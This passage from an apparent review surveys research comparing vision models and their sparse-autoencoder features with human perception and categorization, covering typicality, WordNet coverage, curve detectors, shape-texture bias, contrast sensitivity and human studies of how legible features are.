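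Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, avoided the problem of words by using judgments about the images themselves. People had seen five photographs from one category, such as five dogs, and picked the most and the least typical. The researchers used five vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, to predict these choices for 785 categories. The best model predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, since there are 20 possible pairs of picks, and disagreement between people limited the achievable accuracy to 32.75%. The best model's improvement over guessing was therefore a little over a third of the largest possible improvement.

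They also compared three ways of scoring an image: its closeness to the category's average, its closeness to stored examples, and its position along a direction that separates the category from others. The separating direction was clearly the best for classifying images, but not for predicting typicality. This result is relevant to features because a feature's strength is much like a position along a direction. Closeness to the average in an ImageNet classifier predicted typicality best, although it did not significantly beat every other combination of scoring method and model.

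Language models also capture category membership better than typicality. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from Rosch's studies and a later one. The models' vectors grouped the items into human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation with typicality was below 0.2.

### Basic-level names from chat models

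Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, gave two open chat models 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 basic-level categories, and asked for the main subject "in minimal words". The answers contained the category's name 60% of the time for Llama 3.2 Vision and 52% for Molmo. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, these rates fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also tend to use more specific names in their own field.

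The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the models prefer the basic level as people do. Scoring by word match counts "sofa" as a failure if the category is "couch", and no one asked people to name the same photographs. In Stoinski and colleagues' data, people's names matched the THINGS noun 66% of the time, so 60% may be close to human behavior, but the images and instructions were different. The drop under the expert prompt could also have another cause. Answers were limited to 30 tokens (short pieces of text), and the expert prompt led the models to use some of them to introduce themselves.

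Like Qwen2-VL's similarity judgments, the written answers may differ from what the vision encoder's vectors contain. Even if the encoder separated beagles from terriers perfectly, the language part could still answer "dog" because that is what people usually write.

### SAE features and the WordNet hierarchy

The most extensive test of features at different levels uses WordNet, a dictionary-like database that links each noun to broader and narrower ones. ImageNet took its 1,000 classes from it. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. Ontological coverage is the share of that category's classes on which the feature fires:

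$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the feature fires}}{\text{classes in the narrowest category containing them}} .$$

One feature at layer 24 fires on seven kinds of bird and has a coverage of 0.119 (7 out of 59). A feature that fires on both of ImageNet's whales and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also fired on submarines, the narrowest shared category would contain nearly every class in ImageNet, and coverage would drop almost to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a single stray class can make a feature's coverage too low. Coverage is also too high for a feature that fires on only one class, since it is automatically 1. The second measure they report, the average number of steps from the classes up to the shared category, helps identify such cases.

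Layer 36 had 90 features that covered several classes with a coverage of exactly 1. They included features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 learned without labels, so this is good evidence that its vectors contain some of these groupings.

Such features are rare, however. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), the same group counted features with a coverage above 0.99 across all layers. There were 479 among 491,520 SAE features, about one in a thousand, compared with 6 among the same number of random vectors and none among DINOv2's 61,440 original dimensions. The zero is unsurprising, because these dimensions are seldom inactive and respond to many unrelated classes.

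Lexicographers compiled WordNet by deciding which noun meanings are kinds of which others, so it isn't a record of how people categorize. In its hierarchy, a penguin is a bird in the same sense as a robin, and no level has special status. It also includes categories that few people use, such as "elasmobranch", the group of sharks and rays. A feature that covers this group perfectly gets the same score as one that covers an everyday category perfectly. People are less systematic. When participants suggested broader categories for the THINGS objects, they might agree on "mammal" for a dog but "animal" for a deer. The database's original paper, *THINGS*, therefore distinguishes the categories that participants provided from those taken from WordNet.

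Features can also form hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs in which a general feature usually fires whenever a specific one does. They tested several types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4, and found mostly two-level hierarchies. One deeper hierarchy, in CLIP, had a general "birds" feature above various kinds of bird, and divided chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also included angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. Another hierarchy grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", which makes sense only in English and presumably comes from CLIP's captions.

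### The missing test of features against typicality

A limited search found no study that compares vision SAE features with property lists, or the features' strengths with typicality ratings, though one may exist. The closest study, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), recorded which SAE features eight language models activate for a category name and for each of the category's members. It measured similarity as the number of features active for both words divided by the number active for at least one. If "bird" and "robin" each activate 50 features and share 20, their similarity is 20/80 = 0.25.

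These similarities had almost no correlation with human typicality for most categories. The models' original vectors did no better, so the SAE may not be the cause. The measure also leaves out how strongly each feature fires, and it compares whole sets of features. A single "bird" feature could follow typicality closely without affecting the result much, because the measure also includes the other 79 features in the example.

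The results for whole vision encoders can't fill this gap either. Cosine similarity depends on everything in the vectors, including color and pose, so even if it correlates weakly with human judgments, a single direction could correlate more strongly. Coverage is measured on individual features, but it records only which classes they fire on. Category consistency in the 162-model study doesn't show whether the objects follow the human order.

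A direct test would also have to separate the effects of the encoder from those of the SAE. Grandien and colleagues found that even when a general feature and a specific one both fire, a strong specific feature tends to go with a weaker general one, which they call a soft form of absorption. If robins are common in the training images and have their own feature, the "bird" feature may fire weakly on them for that reason alone. It would then fire more strongly on penguins than on robins, even if DINOv2's own vectors placed robins nearer the center of the category. Comparing the feature with a linear probe for "bird" on the same vectors would help show whether the encoder or the SAE is responsible.

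THINGS already supplies the photographs for such a test, and THINGSplus supplies the typicality scores. Researchers would need to choose the "bird" feature without looking at those scores, and to account for how large the bird appears in each picture. The test should include the most photographs of the least typical birds, because a feature that actually represents "small bird on a branch" will respond to sparrows but not to ostriches.

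## Do features respond to controlled stimuli as human vision does?

Photographs of robins and penguins differ in size, background and pose, so it is hard to tell which of these a feature responds to. Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus, addresses this by varying one property in small steps and keeping the rest fixed. Researchers have used this method to compare whole encoders with people and have run similar tests on single neurons and features, but they have hardly ever compared a single feature with people.

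### Thresholds and tuning curves

To measure how well someone sees faint stripes, researchers show two pictures, one striped and one plain gray, and ask which has the stripes. At very low contrast, the person can only guess and is right half the time. The person's threshold is the contrast at which they reach a set accuracy, such as 75%. For patterns that are easy to see, researchers ask for a different judgment, such as which of two patterns looks stronger.

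Researchers can vary one property of a picture in steps and record a feature's strength at each step. A plot of strength against that property is called a tuning curve, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes as a standard method in neuroscience. For example, a feature might have a strength of 2.0 on a vertical line, 1.0 on a line tilted by 20 degrees and 0 on a horizontal one. Its half-width, the distance from the peak to the point where strength falls to half its maximum, is then 20 degrees. Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, like the edited birds in Klotz and colleagues' study, supply only two points on such a curve. They can show whether a feature responds to stripes, but not how long a spot must get before the feature responds to it as a stripe.

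### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough work of this kind on individual units predates vision SAEs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. Many of the images that most strongly activated one of these neurons showed clocks, so a labeler who saw only those images could have called it a clock detector.

The researchers instead drew simple curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. The activation fell gradually as the curve turned away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Changing the radius had much less effect, and changing the color had hardly any. The other neurons had similar tuning curves that peaked at other orientations.

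A neuron like this might respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. To check, the researchers drew angles, each made of two straight lines. The neuron fired when either line ran in the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the two lines together came closest to that curve. As the researchers rounded the corner, the peak response rose with each step. The neuron therefore prefers curves but also responds to angles.

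The images that most activate the neuron could not have established this, because they don't show whether it needs the hands and numerals of a clock. They also all activate the neuron strongly, so they don't show where its response ends. Drawings can test both, but only with shapes that someone thinks to draw. To look for other triggers, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 ordinary images by hand, without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the sorting missed.

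Drawings can also mislead. One neuron in the next layer responded to drawings like a curve detector, but with puzzling responses at two other orientations. Photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, which points to a difference from human vision.

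The ten neurons left gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on part of the same layer and tested its features with the same kind of drawings. Some features matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger.

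These curve features may not be separate detectors. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the SAE whose basic unit is a block of several directions. A single block was active for curves of every orientation, and the position within the block indicated the orientation. They conclude that the separate curve features are an artifact of the SAE, which has to divide a continuous range into discrete features. "Curve facing left" can therefore be an accurate label for a feature even though the network has no boundary between that category and its neighbors.

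None of these studies compared the tuning curves with human ones, although suitable data exist. Looking at a curved line for a while distorts how the next one looks. In *Orientation tuning of curvature adaptation reveals both curvature-polarity-selective and non-selective mechanisms*, Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) measured how this effect depends on the first line's orientation. They found evidence of some mechanisms that distinguish which way a line bends and others that don't. Similarly, the largest component of Fel and colleagues' block changes when a curved line is turned by 180 degrees, and the second largest doesn't. No one has tested whether the widths of the tuning curves also agree.

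### Shape against texture

Most comparisons with people have tested whole models rather than individual features. The best-known is the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses image stylization to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear's shape with a clock's texture. If a classifier names the shape in *n*<sub>s</sub> images and the texture in *n*<sub>t</sub>, its shape bias is *n*<sub>s</sub>/(*n*<sub>s</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub>). Convolutional networks mostly chose the texture, whereas people mostly chose the shape, and this result became a standard example of how machine vision differs from human vision.

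That example now looks doubtful. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the test's 1,280 images don't show both cues clearly. When 88 people tried to identify the textures, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratio is also a poor summary, because a model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. The usual scoring also considers only a short list of classes. When the researchers allowed every class, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

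Their replacement uses cleaner images of each cue and scores a model by how high it ranks the correct label among all classes: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, or practically no preference. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models in the study preferred shape. The new scores have a weakness too, because ten of the classes have distinctive shapes and another ten have distinctive textures, and the balance depends partly on which group is easier.

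In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They suppressed shape, texture or color in images and tested people and networks on them. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, while ViTs and newer convolutional designs did so less. But models for medical images relied more on color, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

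### Seeing faint patterns

Contrast is easier to control than shape, and vision scientists have measured human responses to it in detail. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...*, gave nine such tests to 45 image encoders. In a typical test, the encoder processes a patch of blurred stripes and a plain gray field, and the difference between the two resulting vectors is the angle between them,

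$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}\right),$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

People can see stripes of medium width at lower contrast than very wide or very fine ones. Suppose the human threshold is 1% contrast for one width and 4% for another. A humanlike encoder should produce the same *S* for the first width at 1% as for the second at 4%. If both contrasts double, to 2% and 8%, the two *S* values should be larger but still equal. The researchers score an encoder by the rank correlation between *S* and contrast, expressed as a multiple of the human threshold.

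None of the encoders matched human thresholds for seeing stripes of different widths. DINOv2 was most sensitive to medium widths, as people are, while OpenCLIP's responses were irregular. Both matched people much better on masking, the effect by which one pattern makes a similar one on top of it harder to see. They also partly reproduced contrast constancy, the effect by which clearly visible stripes of equal contrast look about equally strong to people whether they are fine or coarse. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders learn about overlapping patterns because the photographs they train on are full of them, while barely visible patterns on a plain background are rare.

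The scores probably overstate the encoders' match to human vision slightly, because the researchers chose the angle over other measures for agreeing best with the human data. But human thresholds depend partly on the optics of the eye, which there is no reason to expect an encoder to reproduce, so a mismatch in thresholds is weak evidence that an encoder's categories differ from ours.

### Lightness, grain and shine in rocks

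Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, studied natural objects instead of simple patterns. They used 360 photographs of rocks, which don't vary in controlled steps but do have human ratings for properties such as lightness and grain size. Chat models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ResNet-50, the researchers used distances between image vectors. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with similar rocks close together, and rotated this space to fit the human one as closely as possible.

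The table gives the correlations with human dimensions after rotation. The last column shows how well each space predicted how people sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories, when used with a model that assigns a rock to the category whose known members are nearest.

| Source of the space | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue | Variance explained in human sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
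| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
| Human similarity ratings | – | – | – | – | 83.5% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted human sorting better than human ratings did. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so noise is the likely reason. Adding five more properties that people had rated almost eliminated the gap (92.7% against 92.1%).

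CLIP's encoder agrees with human judgments of lightness, grain and shine, but its space contains almost nothing corresponding to hue. GPT-4o's result for hue was weak because the information didn't lie along one of the original axes of its space. When the researchers gave that space ten dimensions instead of eight before rotating it, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80.

### Why a whole encoder and its features can disagree

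An encoder can match people on lightness and shininess after its feature space is rotated, even if every feature mixes the two. Agreement can also depend on several features at once. Suppose feature A responds most strongly to vertical stripes and feature B to stripes tilted by 40 degrees. Both responses weaken if the stripes become fainter, but if vertical stripes tilt towards 40 degrees, A's response weakens and B's strengthens. A's response alone can't distinguish a tilt from a loss of contrast, but the ratio of A to B can. Together the two features could detect small tilts as well as people do, even though each would fail the test separately.

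A similarity test can also miss a property that the encoder represents, because similarity depends on everything in the vectors. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight families of vision transformer, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, images of striped patches at 36 orientations. In the later layers of most models, patches with similar orientations no longer had especially similar vectors. But a linear regression could still predict orientation from the vectors in every model and layer, explaining more than 95% of the variance. For example, if orientation changes the vector by at most 1 along one direction and stripe width changes it by up to 10 along another, orientation contributes at most 1 to the squared distance between two vectors, while width contributes up to 100. The encoder would seem to ignore orientation in a similarity test, even though one direction tracked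 it perfectly. An SAE might not find such a direction, because unlike the regression, it isn't given the correct orientations to learn from.

### What researchers have tested on SAE features

Mohan and colleagues also come closest to a psychophysical test of SAE features in current encoders. They trained a small SAE at each of nine depths in each model and measured the features' tuning curves for orientation. The selective features mostly had half-widths between 15 and 40 degrees, similar to those of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. These selective features were most common in early and middle layers.

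These results are preliminary. Each SAE had 2,048 features and was trained on only 256 photographs. A feature counted as selective if its tuning curve favored one orientation more strongly than about 95% of shuffled versions of that curve. Tuning curves tend to be smooth, and shuffling makes them jagged, so a feature whose response drifts only slightly with orientation might pass. The features were also compared with neurons, not with what people can see.

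Fel and colleagues tested how DINOv3 responds to lighting by rendering twelve objects as the sun moved around them. They found one block whose strength followed the amount of light reaching the object and another that followed the amount of shadow. They chose these blocks because they varied with the lighting in the same renderings, so the match needs to be confirmed on new objects. They also compared the blocks with physical light rather than with human perception. White paper looks white in both shade and sunlight, so a feature that tracks the light exactly would differ from human judgments of lightness.

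No published study appears to have measured people's thresholds or choices for the property named in an SAE feature's label and compared them with the feature's tuning curve.

### An experiment on a "stripes" feature

Existing tools are enough to run such an experiment. Suppose a labeler has named two DINOv3 features "stripes". Researchers draw bird bellies with dark marks and lengthen the marks in steps, from round spots to long bands, while keeping the total dark area constant. People see each picture briefly and answer "spots" or "stripes", and the researchers record both features' activations on the same pictures. The results below are invented.

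| Length of marks ÷ width | People who answer "stripes" | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 92% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 99% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Long stripes activate both features equally, so the features' top images could look the same. But A's activation rises at the point where people change their answer, while B already responds to round spots at nearly half strength. "Dark markings" would be a better name for B.

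Feature strength has no natural unit, so a researcher could make B match people's boundary too by counting it as active only at 1.9 or above. The experiment therefore needs more sets of pictures. The researchers would choose each feature's cutoff using black marks on white, then keep that cutoff for brown marks on yellow, fainter marks and bellies seen from the side. If people's boundary stays near 4 and B's moves to 2 or 8, B matched on the first set only because of the chosen cutoff.

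A linear probe for spots and stripes would show whether DINOv3's vectors encode the boundary between them even if no single feature does. Testing a random sample of features, including illegible ones, would show how often a match occurs by chance. Comparing two halves of the participants would show how close a match is possible. The researchers should repeat the test with realistic renderings, because flat drawings may be unlike most of DINOv3's training images.

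The method suits properties that vary along a scale, such as the length of a mark, the bend of a curve or the angle of the sun. It is much harder to apply to the "Brazil" feature in CLIP, because there is no obvious way to vary how Brazilian a picture is in measured steps. An image generator could produce a series of pictures that changes gradually from Rio de Janeiro to Machu Picchu, but the position of the boundary would depend on how the generator spaced them.

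## Can people predict where a feature fires and say what it stands for?

For most features, nobody knows of a property, such as the length of a stripe, that researchers could vary in steps. Researchers can instead show people images that activate a feature and test whether they can then predict how it will respond to a new image.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced a forced-choice version of this test. A participant sees two sets of nine images, one on each side of the screen. The images in one set strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1, and those in the other activate it very weakly. (A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.) Two new images appear in the middle, and the participant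 has to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly, so guessing is right half the time.

The researchers tested whether synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, help people understand it. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Units handpicked as interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant, though the two experiments had just 10 and 23 participants.

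Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the same test to a much larger group. The test covered 767 units across nine models, and 76,000 responses passed quality checks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model. Most differences between models were not significant, and units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data.

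These scores depended on easy questions, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers took them from slightly less extreme positions, such as the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply for both models they retested, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People had learned to recognize what activates a unit most, but they were much worse at predicting its response to other images.

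### Answering by elimination

Participants can also get the right answer without understanding the unit. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which it is easier to work out that the unit has nothing to do with monkeys than to say what it does respond to. The weakly activating images show monkeys, and so does one of the two new images, so the other one must be correct.

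They tried to prevent this by taking the weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. People then scored 76.2% on ResNet50 neurons and 85.1% on directions that matrix factorization, a dictionary method, found in the same layers. Matrix factorization is not an SAE, but the result supports the general advice to study directions instead of neurons. After looking through the trials, however, the researchers judged that matching the categories had only partly worked.

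In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how well people can do by elimination alone. They repeated the original task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing about the unit from these images, so they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 32 × 32 pixel patches. Borowski and colleagues had missed this effect because their control removed all the example images, including the weakly activating ones that make elimination possible.

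The two baselines differ, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues reported about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that people understand a share *k* of the units and always get those right. On the rest they fall back on elimination and do as well as in the control, with accuracy *b*. Their overall accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, which gives

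$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}.$$

For ResNet-50, *k* is (0.83 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.58. For ViT-B/32, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / 0.464, or about 0.57, so the models are nearly tied on this measure. The control is a good reason to distrust the original ranking, but it is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong image to eliminate. They used these tasks to test SAE features from six encoders: two supervised ViTs (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B), DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The last four, which were trained on very large collections without a fixed list of labels, are often called foundation models. All the encoders except ViT-S are about the same size.

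The researchers used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every encoder to choose comparable features, with one photograph for each of the broader classes behind ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's vectors to predict the labels. A feature's importance for a photograph is its strength multiplied by the rate at which the classifier's score changes with that strength. For example, a feature with a strength of 2.0 that adds 0.5 to the "mud turtle" score per unit of strength has an importance of 1.0. It ranks above a feature with a strength of 3.0 that adds 0.2 per unit, which has an importance of 0.6.

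The researchers kept the three most important features for each photograph, excluding those that fire on more than 10% of patches. This produced 1,677 trials per encoder. Some features were kept for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

In both tasks, participants first study a feature's synthetic image and its nine photographs with heatmaps. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, records how the feature's strength changes, and gives the highest values to the parts that affect it most. Participants then either click where they think the feature fires in a new photograph (the localization task) or write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 (the description task).

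The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. A pilot had shown that testing more features gives a more stable average for an encoder than testing the same features repeatedly, so each feature received only about one to three clicks on average. This is enough data to compare encoders but not to judge a particular feature.

### What a score of 0.5 means

The score for a click depends on the heatmap's value at that point. Raw values aren't comparable between features, so the researchers convert the value to *p*, the share of the heatmap's pixels that have the same value or a lower one. Percentiles alone are not enough either, because some heatmaps have one sharp peak while others are spread out. The score therefore also uses *p*<sub>μ</sub>, the percentile of the heatmap's average value:

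$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu}, & p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}, & p \ge p_\mu. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the average value lies at the 70th percentile. A click at the average scores 0.5. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the average and the maximum in percentile terms, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile is halfway between the minimum and the average, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

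Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicking would not usually score 0.5. In the example, 70% of random clicks would land below the heatmap's average and have a mean score of 0.25, while the other 30% would have a mean score of 0.75, giving 0.40 overall. For a sharply focused heatmap whose average lies at the 90th percentile, random clicks would score only 0.30. The formula puts different features on one scale, but the score for random clicking varies from feature to feature.

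People who don't understand a feature would probably click on the main object in a photograph rather than at random, and a feature that helps to classify the photograph often fires on that object. The study didn't test the localization task with uninformative examples, the kind of control that exposed the problem with the forced-choice task. We therefore don't know how well a participant could do by clicking on the main object every time.

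### How the descriptions are scored

The researchers score the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* measures whether a description fits the images. They cut a 96 × 96 pixel square from each of the nine photographs, around the heatmap's peak. CLIP then converts the squares and the description into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description and each square. Using small squares favors specific descriptions, such as "stingray's bulging eyes", over general ones, such as "stingray". Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with images from other features averaged 0.19.

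*Agreement* measures how similarly different people describe a feature. A language model converts their descriptions into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between pairs. Even descriptions of two unrelated animal features would probably have some similarity, and the study gives no chance level, so the scores are useful only for comparing encoders.

### Six encoders compared

The table gives the median localization, plausibility and agreement scores for each encoder, with localization multiplied by 100, along with the average confidence.

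| Encoder | Localization | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models on all three measures of legibility. If a heatmap's average lies at the 70th percentile, ViT-B's score of 86 corresponds to a click at about the 92nd percentile, and DINOv2's score of 71 to a click at about the 83rd. People could locate features reasonably well in every encoder, but less precisely in DINOv2 and SigLIP.

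The differences in plausibility look tiny because the scores span a narrow range. SigLIP's descriptions score about three-quarters as far above the chance level of 0.19 as ViT-B's do.

Encoders that scored well on one measure tended to score well on the others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84. Colin and colleagues suggest that one task may be enough in future studies. That may be reasonable for ranking encoders, but the tasks aren't interchangeable for a single feature. People in the study located some features well but described them badly, and did the reverse with others.

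### Confidence without understanding

DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings, although it came last in localization and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Its lead was small (3.68, compared with 3.38 for the lowest encoder), so people were about equally confident with every encoder. Confidence correlated only weakly with how plausible a description was (0.34) and how well it agreed with other people's descriptions (0.30).

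Earlier results from Zimmermann and colleagues were more encouraging. In the forced-choice task with photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all the models. But that task offers only two answers, whereas a description can be wrong in many ways. Someone who sees nine photographs of rabbits may be confident that the feature responds to rabbits, when it may respond to the ears, the fur or the grass. Labels therefore still need testing, even when the labeler is confident.

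### Do better encoders have less legible features?

Colin and colleagues conclude that legibility is unrelated to performance. They compared the scores with performance on three benchmarks: classifying ImageNet images, labeling every pixel in ADE20K scenes, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations was significant.

With only six encoders, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The three correlations with ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and the three with pixel labeling from −0.54 to −0.77. Only the object-grouping benchmark gave values near zero. These results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong tradeoff.

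A much larger study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with an automatic measure of image similarity and applied it to 835 models. The results point towards a tradeoff, since more accurate classifiers tended to have units that were harder to interpret. The study tested individual units rather than SAE features, so it doesn't establish whether SAEs show the same tradeoff. But neither study gives any reason to expect features to become easier to interpret as encoders improve.

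### Focused features are easier to read

The best predictor of legibility was locality, meaning how much a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with the Hoyer index,

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where *x* lists the heatmap's *n* pixel values, ‖*x*‖₁ is their sum and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, *H* is 1 if only one pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are. Across the six encoders, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localization, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Agreement with human similarity judgments across broad categories also predicted legibility, though less strongly.

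Focused features are probably easier to interpret because they highlight something specific, such as a beak, that people can point to and name. When a heatmap covers half the photograph, people have to guess which part matters.

The Hoyer index ignores where the active pixels are, so two neighboring pixels get the same value as two in opposite corners. The researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress as image files, since scattered spots compress less well than a single patch. More compressible heatmaps tended to go with higher scores, but the correlation was significant only for agreement.

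Showing only a small square around the heatmap's peak is unlikely to explain why DINOv2 did worse than ViT-B. When the researchers used whole photographs instead, ViT-B's lead grew slightly, from 0.014 to 0.021. The method could, however, account for part of the link with plausibility. If a feature depends on a whole street scene, the small square may show only a window, and an accurate description such as "crowded street" would score badly.

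A pattern across six encoders doesn't show which features within an encoder people will understand. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a pattern among the units of individual models, using a different measure of concentration, the local contrast in a unit's activations. They found only weak correlations with legibility, from −0.24 to 0.14.

It is also unclear whether training an encoder to have more focused features would make them easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues present DINOv3 as an encouraging case because its training promotes local features and its localization score is almost 9 points above DINOv2's. But the two encoders also differ in other ways, including their training images, and CLIP matched DINOv3 in localization without training that promotes local features. People's descriptions of DINOv2's and DINOv3's features were also about equally plausible.

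### Do the results depend on the heatmaps and the SAEs?

The localization scores depend on RISE heatmaps correctly showing where a feature is. To check this, the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were now close behind and ahead of ViT-S (69.2). DINOv2 scored 64.9 and SigLIP 57.8. Some decline is natural, since participants had learned from RISE heatmaps. Still, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are better supported than a general gap between supervised and foundation models.

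Both methods alter the image and record how the feature reacts, not which patches it fires on. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) shows that the two can differ greatly. For several ImageNet classes, the three most important features in a DINO encoder included one that fires on patches away from the object, but only if the object is somewhere in the image. In a photograph of a rabbit, such a feature fires on the background and stops firing when the rabbit is removed. A heatmap made by hiding parts of the image highlights the rabbit, so a participant who clicks on the rabbit gets a high score, even though the feature fires everywhere else. Colin and colleagues also chose the three most important features for each photograph, so their sample may well include some features like this.

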